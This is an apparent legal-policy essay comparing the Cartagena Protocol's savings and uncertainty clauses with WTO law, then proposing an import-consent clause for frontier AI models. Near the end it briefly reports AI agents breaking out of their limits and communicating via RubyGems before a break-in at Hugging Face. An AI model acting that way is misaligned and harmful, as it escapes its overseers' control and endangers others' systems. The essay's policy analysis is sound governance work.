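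The Miami Group of exporters wanted the Protocol to state that it did not affect existing rights and obligations. The EU wanted it to say nothing on the subject. Silence would have favored the Protocol, because a later treaty normally prevails between states that have joined both, and the WTO agreements dated from 1994. The chairman of the working group proposed a compromise copied from Article 22 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which earlier agreements would prevail unless exercising rights under them would seriously damage or threaten biodiversity. Most developing countries accepted this, but the exporters and the EU did not.

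The Americans gave two reasons for wanting the clause. A treaty that covered microbes, fish, forests and food might accidentally alter other agreements, such as those on biological weapons or plant pests. Governments might also use the Protocol to protect their own producers or to refuse imports without scientific grounds. In the formal sessions, almost every government denied that it wanted to change its other obligations. Saffrin writes that a few admitted in private that they hoped the Protocol would give them room to avoid some WTO rules, but outsiders cannot check this account. After the Appellate Body ruled against Europe's ban in the hormone case in January 1998, less than a month before the fourth round of biosafety talks, the Americans also suspected the EU of trying to win back through the Protocol what it had lost at the WTO.

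The solution came from the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, whose negotiators had settled a similar dispute in 1998. They put a savings clause in the preamble, between a sentence on mutual support and one saying there was no "hierarchy" between agreements. This idea got little support in Cartagena. Midway through the last round in Montreal, in January 2000, the chair of the group working on the issue proposed it again. The EU objected at first, but governments accepted it in the final hours, with the last sentence changed to say that the clause would not "subordinate" the Protocol.

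### What the two sides read into it

On the American reading, which Saffrin defends, WTO rights and obligations continue unchanged. She argues that the savings clause has the same effect in the preamble as it would elsewhere, because the preamble is part of a treaty's text and a savings clause only declares what the parties intend. In her view, the no-subordination recital means that environmental agreements have no lower status than trade agreements, but it does not restore any power that the savings clause has taken away.

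Opponents of the savings clause can answer that the no-subordination recital cancels it, in which case the Protocol would prevail as the later treaty. This is the strongest version of the EU's position, but in *EC–Biotech* the EC asked only that the panel take the Protocol into account when interpreting WTO rules. Hagen and Weiner took neither side in *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000). They found that the two recitals appear to contradict each other and that a preamble carries less weight than an operative article.

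Saffrin's best argument is that an interpreter must give every clause a meaning. If the no-subordination recital cancelled the savings clause, the Protocol would do the opposite of what the savings clause plainly says. But the same rule counts against her, because her reading leaves the no-subordination recital with almost no legal effect. The negotiators also knew how to write a firmer clause, since Article 2(3) protects states' rights at sea in the operative text, but they protected trade rules only in a recital.

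The best reading is probably one that gives effect to all three recitals. On this reading, WTO obligations survive, but where a WTO rule can be read in more than one way, an interpreter should prefer a meaning that leaves room for the Protocol. This would help Verania with ambiguous words such as "insufficient" in Article 5.7, but it would not remove the clear duties to seek information and review the measure.

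The savings clause also covers only "existing" agreements, so on its wording it protects the WTO agreements of 1994 but not a trade agreement concluded after the Protocol, such as the USMCA. This is little help to an importing country, because under the ordinary rule the trade agreement would then prevail as the later treaty.

### Articles 2(4), 26 and 24

Under Article 2(4), a Party's stricter measures must respect its "other obligations under international law". Norland can argue that the Protocol never calls for a refusal, so every refusal is stricter than the Protocol and must satisfy WTO law. Verania can reply that Article 10(3) lists prohibition among the ordinary decisions, so a refusal applies the Protocol rather than exceeding it. Verania has the stronger argument, because Article 26, on socio-economic considerations, repeats the condition about international obligations and Article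 10(6) does not, which suggests that the negotiators left it out on purpose.

A state with a moratorium like Peru's cannot give that reply, because the moratorium rests on Article 2(4) itself. But Hagen and Weiner's point about Article 26 also applies here. If the Protocol has replaced a WTO rule between two states, that rule may no longer be one of their "international obligations". A clause that refers to a state's other obligations therefore cannot settle which of them are still in force.

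Article 24 requires trade with non-Parties to be consistent with the Protocol's objective. This duty binds only Parties, such as Verania, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. In principle, Verania could therefore owe the other Parties a cautious import policy while owing a non-Party open access under WTO law. But Article 24 requires so little that Verania can satisfy it with a refusal that also complies with the SPS Agreement.

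### Is a permission in conflict with a prohibition?

A tribunal has to find that the two treaties conflict before it asks which one prevails. Under the narrow definition, which Saffrin uses, treaties conflict only if a state cannot obey one without breaking the other. Verania can always obey both, either by adding research and a review date to its refusal or by admitting the seed. The treaties therefore do not conflict under this definition, and the SPS Agreement applies in full.

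The wider definition comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its study of how the branches of international law fit together, *Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006), finds a conflict wherever two rules "suggest different ways of dealing with a problem" (quoted in the blog post *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link*, 2006). WTO panels have differed. In the 1997 bananas dispute, a panel accepted that a rule conflicts with another WTO agreement if it forbids what that agreement explicitly permits. A year later, the panel on Indonesian cars used a narrower test.

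The narrow definition of conflict always favours the treaty that prohibits, so governments could negotiate a right in a later treaty and find that it had no effect against an older ban. But under the wide definition, any general permission could release states from specific promises that they never discussed when negotiating the permission. Article 10(6) is weak support for a conflict even under the wide definition. Saffrin argues that it does not authorise a decision that breaks another agreement. Its wording suggests that it only removes an objection within the Protocol, and if so, it grants no permission that the SPS Agreement could override.

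### The rule on successive treaties

If Verania gets past that point, the order of priority comes from Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It applies to successive treaties on the same subject matter and works in three steps:

1. If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or is not to be considered incompatible with it, the other treaty prevails.
2. If it does not, the earlier treaty applies between states that have joined both only as far as it is compatible with the later one.
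3. Between a state that has joined both treaties and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they have in common governs.

Norland relies on step 1 and the savings clause. Verania relies on step 2 and has to argue that the no-subordination recital cancels the savings clause. Gaston and Abate write that the Vienna rules do not apply to a treaty with a savings clause. This is not quite right, because step 1 is itself a Vienna rule and sets out how the tribunal should treat such a treaty.

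Norland may also argue that the treaties cover different subjects, since one concerns health measures of every kind and the other only living modified organisms. The Commission's study gives this argument little weight. Its test is whether the two rules point a state in different directions when applied, because almost any two treaties could be treated as unrelated if the test were how their subjects are labelled.

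Verania would still have to persuade the panel to let the Protocol override a WTO rule. The dispute settlement rules limit panels to WTO claims and forbid them to add to or diminish the rights and obligations in the WTO agreements. The Commission's study distinguishes the claims a panel may hear from the law it may use to decide them. It finds no WTO provision that explicitly limits the applicable law, so a panel may still be able to use other treaties. According to a 2006 United Nations record, a speaker in the General Assembly's legal committee took the stricter view that WTO panels are constrained by their terms of reference, so other branches of law can have only limited influence on WTO law.

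Verania's defence of a refusal without research or review therefore works only if the uncertainty clause grants a right, a right can conflict with a prohibition, the savings clause has no effect, and a WTO panel may apply the result. If each of these four points had an independent 50% chance of being right, the defence would succeed one time in sixteen. These odds are invented, but they illustrate why a government should not rest a refusal on the argument that the Protocol prevails.

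### Reading WTO rules in the light of the Protocol

A more modest argument leaves the SPS Agreement in force and uses the Protocol to interpret it. WTO panels follow the customary rules of treaty interpretation, which the Vienna Convention sets out. Article 31(3)(c) requires an interpreter to consider relevant rules of international law that are "applicable in the relations between the parties". The dispute is over whether "the parties" are all WTO members or only the governments in the case.

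The *EC–Biotech* panel read "the parties" as all WTO members. *New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006), a blog post on the interim report by trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, takes this to mean that a panel need not consider a treaty that binds the disputing governments but not all other WTO members. The United States had not joined the Protocol, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it, so the panel had no duty to take it into account.

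The panel did not decide Norland's case. The post *WTO and MEAs* (2007) notes that the panel took no position on disputes where all the governments involved, but not all WTO members, have joined the other treaty. The panel also accepted that a treaty like the Protocol is a rule of international law. If such a rule applied and a WTO provision had several permissible meanings, the panel would choose the meaning most in accord with the rule. Quoting that passage could help Verania somewhat.

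WTO adjudicators can also use other treaties as evidence of what words ordinarily mean. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), a dispute about an American ban on shrimp caught without protecting sea turtles, the Appellate Body used environmental treaties to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" include living ones. The United States had not joined all of those treaties. According to the *EC–Biotech* panel, a panel may consult other treaties as it would a dictionary if it finds them informative, but need not. The EC had listed eight parts of the Protocol, including Articles 10 and 11 and Annex III, without explaining how they related to the WTO provisions in dispute. The panel considered them but did not find it "necessary or appropriate" to rely on them.

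Verania should avoid that mistake by connecting a specific provision of the Protocol to a specific word in the SPS Agreement. For example, it could argue that Annex III covers harm in the likely receiving environment, so evidence is "insufficient" under Article 5.7 if none of it concerns teosinte in Verania. Norland could reply that negotiators may have given a term a special meaning in the Protocol, and that the panel warned that negotiated wording may not reflect ordinary meaning.

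If the precautionary principle were customary international law, it would bind nearly every state, so the EC could invoke it even against exporters that had not joined the Protocol. The panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as custom and left the question open, as the Appellate Body had done in its 1998 hormones ruling. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. That strengthens the argument, but under the hormones ruling a panel still could not use precaution to override the SPS Agreement's text.

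### The criticism and the later rulings

The International Law Commission's study disagreed with the panel's reading of "the parties". If every WTO member must have joined a treaty before a panel has to consider it, hardly any environmental treaty will qualify, because WTO membership is so wide. Each large treaty would then develop in isolation from the others. The study preferred to ask whether the governments in the dispute had joined the other treaty, a test that Norland and Verania would meet.

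This is a strong criticism, but its authority is limited. The study commented on the panel's interim report, before the panel issued its final one in September 2006. The Commission's collective conclusions are also more cautious than the study. Under them, other treaties are "of particular relevance" when the parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined them, and this wording does not clearly favor either test. The panel's position can also be defended on the ground that if the Protocol changed the meaning of Article 5.7 between Norland and Verania but not between Verania and the United States, one WTO rule would have two meanings.

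The Appellate Body has returned twice to the question of who "the parties" are without answering it. In *EC–Large Civil Aircraft* (2011), on subsidies to Airbus, the EU relied on a 1992 aircraft agreement with the United States. The Appellate Body advised caution with agreements that not all WTO members have joined, because the purpose of interpretation is to establish the members' common intention. It also wanted to take due account of each member's other obligations, and called for a "delicate balance" between the two. It did not have to define "the parties", because it found that the 1992 agreement was not relevant to the WTO term in question.

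*Peru–Agricultural Products* (2015) is worse for Verania. Guatemala challenged Peru's variable duties on maize, sugar, rice and milk. Peru answered that a free trade agreement between the two countries, which Peru had not ratified, let it keep them. The Appellate Body again left "the parties" undefined and found the agreement irrelevant to interpreting the WTO rules. It added that members who want to depart from those rules among themselves must do so through provisions in the WTO agreements, such as those on free trade areas. The Commission's study had been more permissive, accepting that some WTO members may restrict trade among themselves if they respect the rights of the others.

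Under these cases, Verania could use the Protocol to help show what WTO terms mean, and perhaps to influence how a panel reads an ambiguous word. A panel would probably not let the Protocol override a clear WTO duty such as review. Governments could still settle the matter themselves, for example through a waiver like the one the WTO granted in 2003 for bans on trade in conflict diamonds. WTO ministers also ordered talks in 2001 on how trade rules relate to "specific trade obligations" in environmental treaties, but governments never finished them. The uncertainty clauses might have fallen outside any deal, because they allow importing countries to act but don't require them to.

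### Verania against three exporters

Which treaty prevails depends on which government complains. The table compares Verania's actual refusal, which includes the study and review date, with the version that has neither.

| Complaining exporter | Rules between it and Verania | Use of the Protocol before a WTO panel | Actual refusal | Refusal without study or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland, a Party to both treaties | WTO rules and the Protocol | A relevant rule on the Commission's test, otherwise a dictionary | Fairly good, mainly because of Article 5.7 | Weak, since Verania must win every disputed step |
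| A WTO member outside the Protocol, like the United States | WTO rules only | At most a dictionary | Nearly as good, on Article 5.7 alone | Very weak |
| A WTO member that only signed the Protocol, like Canada or Argentina | WTO rules, plus a thin duty that comes with signature | At most a dictionary | As for an outsider | Very weak |

When a dispute involves a country that has not joined the Protocol, step 3 of Article 30 settles which treaty prevails. In *Treaties in Collision* (2002), the original version of her article, Saffrin notes that this holds "regardless of any savings clause". The long dispute over the recitals therefore made no legal difference to trade with the United States, the largest exporter in the talks, as long as it stayed out of the Protocol.

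Canada's signature adds very little to Verania's case. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. A complaint about one refusal would hardly defeat the Protocol's object and purpose. Verania might embarrass Canada by citing the signature, but the signature would not give Verania a right to refuse Canadian seed.

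Verania also cannot choose which countries challenge its refusal. WTO rules do not require a complainant to show that the measure has injured its own exports, so the United States could also bring a case if American companies had an interest in the maize. One panel would then hear complaints from a country bound by the Protocol and a country that is not, and would be reluctant to read Article 5.7 differently for each. This is the best practical reason for Verania to write every refusal as though the exporting country were not a party to the Protocol.

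### Where a case could be heard

Norland would choose the WTO, because Verania cannot refuse a panel there and a ruling can lead to tariffs. The Appellate Body lost its last member in November 2020. While it remains empty, Verania might avoid a bad ruling by appealing, whatever the merits of its argument about the Protocol, unless both it and the complainant had joined the substitute arbitration scheme. The EU, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan have joined, but the United States has not. However, the EU and Brazil have passed laws that let them retaliate against a country that appeals in this way.

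An authoritative ruling on what "the parties" means is also less likely now that the Appellate Body has no members. Nobody appealed *EC–Biotech* when the Appellate Body could still hear appeals. Arbitrators under the substitute appeal scheme could now take up the question, but their award would bind only the governments in that case.

Article 27 of the Convention on Biological Diversity governs disputes under both the Convention and the Protocol. The governments must first negotiate, and may ask a third party to mediate. A case goes to binding arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both governments have accepted the same procedure. Only a handful of states, including Austria, Latvia and the Netherlands, have accepted either in advance. Without such agreement, one side can demand conciliation, in which a commission proposes a solution that the governments must consider in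 good faith but need not adopt. Verania could use conciliation against Norland to obtain a favourable opinion on the Protocol, but not against the United States, which never joined the Convention. Canada and Argentina joined the Convention but have no obligations under the Protocol, so a dispute with them could concern only the Convention.

An arbitral tribunal under Article 27 might also be more willing than a WTO panel to give effect to the Protocol. Verania could argue there that Article 22 of the Convention applies to the Protocol, because Article 32 of the Protocol applies the Convention's provisions "relating to its protocols". Article 22 would make earlier trade rights give way where exercising them would seriously damage or threaten biodiversity. Hagen and Weiner doubt this argument because the phrase probably covers only provisions that expressly deal with protocols. The exporters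 and the EU had also rejected the Article 22 wording in the negotiations.

Norland can also go to the Protocol's Compliance Committee if it believes that Verania has broken the Protocol and harmed Norland. The committee can recommend advice, assistance or an action plan, and the meeting of the Parties can issue a caution or publish the case. None of these measures decides whether a refusal is lawful under the SPS Agreement. The committee's procedure is also separate from Article 27, so its findings would not bind a tribunal.

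The same dispute could end up before two forums. In 2000 the EU complained at the WTO that Chile was keeping EU swordfish boats out of its ports, and Chile took the EU to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over conservation of the fish. The governments suspended both cases in 2001 and later settled, so neither body ruled. Zhao (2020) suggests that WTO and Protocol bodies cooperate to prevent conflicts between the SPS Agreement and the Protocol before a dispute reaches a court. That could help officials write refusals that satisfy both treaties, but governments would need to agree on matters they left open when they negotiated the Protocol in Montreal.

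Saffrin reported in 2002 that no government had yet filed a WTO complaint against a measure another had taken under a multilateral environmental agreement. *EC–Biotech* was the closest case, but the EC's measures rested on European law and the complainants were not Parties to the Protocol. The Protocol's priority would be tested only if an importer refused seed without research or review, an exporter that had joined the Protocol filed a complaint, and the two did not settle. Most of the large exporters that might file one have not joined.

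## Writing a similar clause for imported frontier AI systems

A drafter who wants the same power over frontier AI systems (those built on the most capable general-purpose models of their time) could start by replacing "living modified organism" with "AI system" in Article 10(6). The sentence would still make sense, but the procedure around it would fit badly because it was designed for goods that an exporter ships and that first arrive on a particular date.

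AI systems reach a country by three routes. People can send requests over the internet to a model running in a data centre abroad. They can download model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on their own machines. Or they can buy a product, such as a car or a medical scanner, with a model inside it.

### The Protocol's elements on each route

| Element | Protocol | Remote access to a model run abroad | Downloaded model weights | Product with a model inside |
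|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated object | One LMO | A version of a model, which the company can change at any time | A file that any user can modify | The product and the model in it |
| Notifier | The exporting Party or the exporter | The company that runs the model | The developer, though anyone can repost the file | The importer, who may know little about the model |
| Border crossing | The first shipment | Every request and reply | One download, then copying inside the country | Customs, unless a later update replaces the model |
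| Evidence | The exporter's data and an Annex III assessment | The company's tests, and outside tests over the connection | Tests by anyone, even with the safeguards removed | Safety tests of the product in its intended use |
| Harm within the importing state | Harm to its biodiversity | Misuse or malfunction there, but also attacks from abroad that a refusal does not stop | The same, with no operator who can cut off a user | Harm where people use the product |
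| Reasons | Written, with a public decision | Written, without details that would help an attacker | Written, but perhaps with nobody to receive them | Written, to the importer |
| Review | On request or new evidence | After each significant change | Possible, but the copies remain | After each significant software update |

A maize line keeps the same inserted gene from season to season, so one decision can cover years of shipments. A company that sells remote access to an AI model can retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter overnight, all under the same product name. If the authority required fresh consent for every change, it would receive more notifications than it could review, but if it never did, its consent to a cautious version could end up covering a dangerous one. The clause therefore has to define which changes are significant enough to require new consent. Reasonable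 candidates are new training that raises scores on tests for a listed hazard, new capabilities such as running code on other computers, and the removal of a safeguard.

Finding a notifier is already a problem in trade with countries outside the Protocol, and it has come up with AI too. The companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union before entering the market. A small country could copy this rule, but a company might leave its market rather than comply.

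A clause for frontier AI could apply when a model is supplied in a country rather than when it crosses the border. The EU AI Act attaches its duties to "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the Act, defines as supplying a model for distribution or use in a commercial activity, paid or free. That covers websites and free downloads as well as physical shipments. However, once someone inside the country has the weights, the authority loses most of its control. Seed also multiplies after it arrives, and Veranian farmers would have passed it from village to village, but weights can be copied in minutes, and the first copy can come from any country.

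Missing local evidence would be a weaker ground for refusing AI models than modified crops, which hurts poorer countries. Verania's best argument was that nobody had studied teosinte hybrids on its territory. But a model that can break into a hospital's network in Ohio can probably break into one in Oslo, and a tester anywhere can measure this. A country could still claim missing local evidence on narrower matters, such as whether a model's safeguards work in its languages or whether its power stations run unusual old software. Annex III's comparison with the unmodified parent organism transfers better to AI, where the equivalent baseline is what people in the country can already do with the models they have.

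The Protocol's requirement that harm fall "in the Party of import" is the part that fits frontier AI worst. A country that keeps modified seed out normally keeps the gene out too, but a criminal abroad can still use a model against the hospitals of a country that refused to import it. Refusal protects the importing state from that kind of harm only if other states refuse too.

### The trade rules for each route

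The SPS Agreement would not apply to such a refusal, because cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control over software are not pests, diseases or contaminants in food, even on the *EC–Biotech* panel's broad reading of those words. The government would therefore not have to base the refusal on a risk assessment under the Agreement. But it also could not use the exception for provisional measures in Article 5.7, so it would need a defence from outside the Agreement.

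For remote access, the main agreement is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each WTO member has its own schedule, which lists the service sectors it opens and on what conditions. Many members opened "computer and related services" in the 1990s or when they joined, but it is unsettled whether that heading covers a chatbot. Exporters can cite *China–Publications* (2009) to argue that it does. In that case, the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to include electronic delivery, reasoning that a general term in a schedule can cover new technology. A country that made no commitment in the sector may close it, but still may not favour one foreign country's services over another's without a recorded exemption. Refusing an American model while admitting an equally dangerous Chinese one could therefore break the rules.

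A full ban carries the most legal risk. In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against remote betting. The United States argued that its commitment to open "other recreational services" was never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body held that it did. It then treated the prohibition as a quota of zero, which GATS forbids in a sector that a member has opened without that limit. On this reasoning, a law against all remote access to foreign frontier models would also be a zero quota. Refusing one model under general criteria looks more like denying a licence, and GATS mainly requires such decisions to be impartial, timely and based on objective criteria. An exporter would argue that a series of refusals amounted to a disguised ban.

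If the refusal breaks a commitment, the government can invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV, which cover measures necessary to protect public order or human life or health, or to enforce other lawful rules on matters such as privacy and safety. A footnote limits the public order exception to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. The government must show that the refusal is necessary, and panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available.

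A government can still justify a measure under this exception when the evidence is uncertain. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), which concerned the similar exception for goods, the Appellate Body accepted that a government can show a measure's contribution through qualitative reasoning, if it tests its hypotheses and supports them with evidence. This is the closest this part of WTO law comes to an uncertainty clause, and it gives governments less latitude than Article 10(6) of the Protocol.

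In *US–Gambling*, the Appellate Body agreed that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and order under these exceptions. The United States still lost because it could not show that it applied the laws evenly. Another federal statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that refuses foreign models while a domestic company sells a comparable one would probably lose for the same reason.

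The security exception in Article XIV *bis* is narrow. Apart from military supplies and nuclear materials, it covers action in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russia's transit restrictions under the equivalent text for goods, held that it could check whether an emergency existed. Importing a new model from a company in a friendly country would hardly be an emergency, though importing one from a state close to armed conflict with the importer might be.

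Whether downloaded weights are a good or a service is unsettled. If they are a service, GATS applies as above. If they are a good, the GATT forbids import bans unless one of its exceptions applies. The WTO's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions does not help, because it did not cover bans. A drafter should assume that either agreement might apply and write reasons that would satisfy both.

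Products come under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which governs mandatory product requirements. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body treated a French ban on products containing asbestos fibres as such a requirement, and a ban on products containing a named AI model looks similar. The rules are fairly favourable to the importing country. Safety and national security are legitimate aims, a panel considers the risks of not achieving them, and the complaining government has to prove that a less restrictive measure would be enough. Governments must usually publish and notify draft rules first, but they can follow a faster procedure for urgent problems. The working paper *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* looks at using these transparency procedures for issues raised by AI in products.

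The digital clauses in newer trade agreements may cause a drafter more trouble than WTO rules. The USMCA limits restrictions on cross-border data transfers and bars governments from demanding access to source code as a condition of importing software. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation, but a law that made every foreign developer hand over its code before entry would probably breach the agreement. Nobody has decided whether model weights count as source code or as an "algorithm expressed in" it.

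In bilateral deals with the United States, Malaysia agreed in October 2025 not to discriminate against American digital services, and Argentina accepted similar terms in February 2026. A refusal that applied equally to all companies could be consistent with these promises, but if only American firms sold models above the threshold, Washington would still complain. The exceptions in digital agreements can also be weak. Bot Populi's *What Does Trade Have to Do with AI Regulation* criticises one agreement with an exception for financial regulation that governments may not use to avoid the agreement's obligations, so the exception has little effect.

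There are other critics besides exporters. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* notes that sanctions aimed at another country's abuse of AI also draw accusations that they breach WTO commitments.

### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission can now take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission first gathers information, then may evaluate the model, and may then request measures.

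*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance when it has too little information to do so otherwise, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an application programming interface (the connection other software uses to send requests to a model) or to its source code. Under *Article 90*, the Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert, and it needs only to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk.

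The evidence needed for an actual restriction is less clear than most summaries suggest. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request three kinds of measure:

1. steps to comply with the Act's ordinary duties for providers;
2. mitigation, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
3. restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

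Only the second item requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern. Read literally, the Commission must meet that threshold to make a company add safeguards, but needs to show only that withdrawal is necessary to have the model withdrawn. A company would argue that the harsher measure cannot require less evidence than the milder one, and EU courts, which require proportionality, would probably be receptive. It is safer to assume that the threshold applies to withdrawals based on risk, while a withdrawal for noncompliance can be based on the breach.

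The European threshold requires more evidence at the start than Article 10(6) does, since a concern must be "substantiated". But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, so the Commission need not wait for damage. The greater difference is timing, because a provider may sell its model in the EU until the Commission objects, whereas an LMO for release cannot be imported until the importing country agrees.

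So far the Commission has taken only the first step, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their limits in several incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

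Individual member states have less freedom. National authorities can pull a high-risk AI system from the market for formal faults such as missing documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*, although the rules for such systems are still taking effect in stages. When a member state restricts an AI system as dangerous and the measure is disputed, the Commission decides whether it is justified. If it is not, the state must withdraw it, according to the unofficial text in Springlex (2024). These limits apparently reflect the EU's experience with national bans on maize and rapeseed.

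Italy acted under data protection law before any of this applied. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, because the company had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service four weeks later after making changes. On 30 January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the two DeepSeek companies after finding their reply to its questions "entirely unsatisfactory". It also opened an investigation.

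According to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, the DeepSeek order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation and was issued because the company's data practices were opaque. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the order as both urgent and definitive. That combination would be awkward under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, under which an urgent measure should be provisional.

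These orders show that a regulator can act against a foreign AI service within days and that a large company may comply. They are poor precedents for an uncertainty clause because the authority did not need to judge how dangerous the models were. It had found that information about personal data was missing or unsatisfactory, which is a breach in itself. The DeepSeek order also covered only one of the three routes. It concerned data that users sent to the companies, so it did not apply to an Italian who downloaded DeepSeek's published weights and ran them at home.

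### Proposals for import controls

The most developed proposal predates the EU's powers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation, leaving companies and individual models to national regulators. Participating states would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal is based on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies, whose members treat badly regulated countries as a risk. In a summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin and that trade pressure would draw in the rest.

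The certification scheme almost reverses the Cartagena design, because a common body judges a whole country once, whereas under the Protocol each importing country decides for itself about one organism. The scheme suits states without laboratories, because they can rely on the certificate. But it doesn't help a state that doubts one model from a certified country, and the ban on goods would be hard to apply if customs officers had to find out which country's AI had helped design a product such as a washing machine. The ban also raises a trade-law problem because it penalises goods that are harmless in themselves.

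Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest that a framework convention on AI could make market access depend on meeting standards for due diligence or risk management. They mention the Cartagena Protocol only in a footnote on how long protocols take (it entered into force ten years after its parent convention). They also warn that proposals for AI institutions often rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies", and the table above suggests that the warning applies here too. In *Black Box Biotech*, ETC Group asks whether AI-designed biology undermines the Protocol's rules on organisms. None of these works proposes an AI version of the uncertainty clauses.

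### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

According to Reuters, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. "Critical" is the top level in the company's safety framework and roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI classed the model as critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began a limited rollout two days later.

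In August, a state with a law copied from the Protocol would have had nothing to refuse, because it had received no notification. If OpenAI had applied then, an official could have named the harm (intrusion into hospitals, banks or power grids), described how a user would cause it, and quoted the developer's own statement as proof that the evidence was unsettled. Article 10(6) would still have caused trouble on Böckenförde's narrow reading, because the doubt was about whether the capability existed at all. An AI clause should therefore mention likelihood as well as extent. Refusing in August would also have done little harm, because no customer had the model yet.

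By 1 September the developer had settled the question of capability, so an authority could have refused the model on an ordinary finding of risk. The remaining uncertainty was about the safeguards. OpenAI has said that the version it sells to the public refuses advanced cyber requests, and it would have objected, fairly, that an authority must assess that version, not the one in the laboratory. But nobody outside the company could know in two days how well those refusals stand up to determined users. The clause would be most useful here because it would let the authority withhold general access until independent testers had tried to break the safeguards, or admit the model on condition that certain functions stay off.

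The dates also show that the Protocol's 270-day decision period is useless for AI and that its rule about silence is essential. No authority can decide in two days. It can only delay the model, and to do that it needs an existing law under which no answer means no consent.

In the EU, the Commission already had its powers on both dates. In August it could have demanded information and perhaps evaluated the model, since Article 92 does not limit evaluations to released models. In September it could have requested a restriction, ideally after an evaluation, though it had had little time to finish one.

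It is less certain how much a refusal would have protected anyone. Refusing the model would have kept Astra's own mistakes out of domestic companies, but it would presumably have stopped few domestic criminals, since most would bypass a geographical block. Foreign attackers would have kept their access, while the country's own security teams would have lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. A model can also do damage abroad before its release, and no import rule covers what a company's models do during its own tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, used the software platform RubyGems to communicate before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

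A sensible decision on 1 September would therefore have been narrower than a ban. The state could have admitted Astra for vetted security teams and refused it for general use and for running critical infrastructure until it had the results of outside tests.

### A short model clause

The following text is written for a national statute:

> 1. No one may offer a covered model in this country, by remote access, as weights or inside a product, without the Authority's written consent. The Authority decides within 60 days of a complete notification. Failure to decide in that time does not count as consent.
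> 2. A model is covered if tests show that it could cause or substantially assist serious harm to life, public safety or essential services, or if its developer cannot rule this out.
> 3. Where a written assessment identifies such a harm in this country and how the model could bring it about, lack of scientific certainty about the likelihood or extent of the harm, due to insufficient relevant information, does not prevent the Authority from refusing consent or setting conditions.
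> 4. The Authority gives reasons, chooses the least restrictive measure that would avoid the harm, and seeks the missing information. A refusal lapses after six months unless the Authority renews it based on a new assessment.
> 5. The Authority treats domestic and foreign models alike. It may not use this article to protect domestic producers.

The Protocol sets no minimum level of harm for refusing an import, but this clause requires the harm to be serious. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and some of them will do minor harm in any country, so without a minimum an official could refuse any such model. The word "serious" also brings the clause closer to the GATS footnote on public order.

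The second choice is how to define a "covered" model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that is easy to check but is a weak indicator of what the model can do. A capability test measures the danger more directly but requires evaluations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found capability-based prohibitions in only a handful of places, with no precedent in domestic AI law. The clause uses the "cannot rule out" wording because developers now make such statements themselves. A company that fears the consequences may stop making them, so the Authority must be free to rely on other people's tests.

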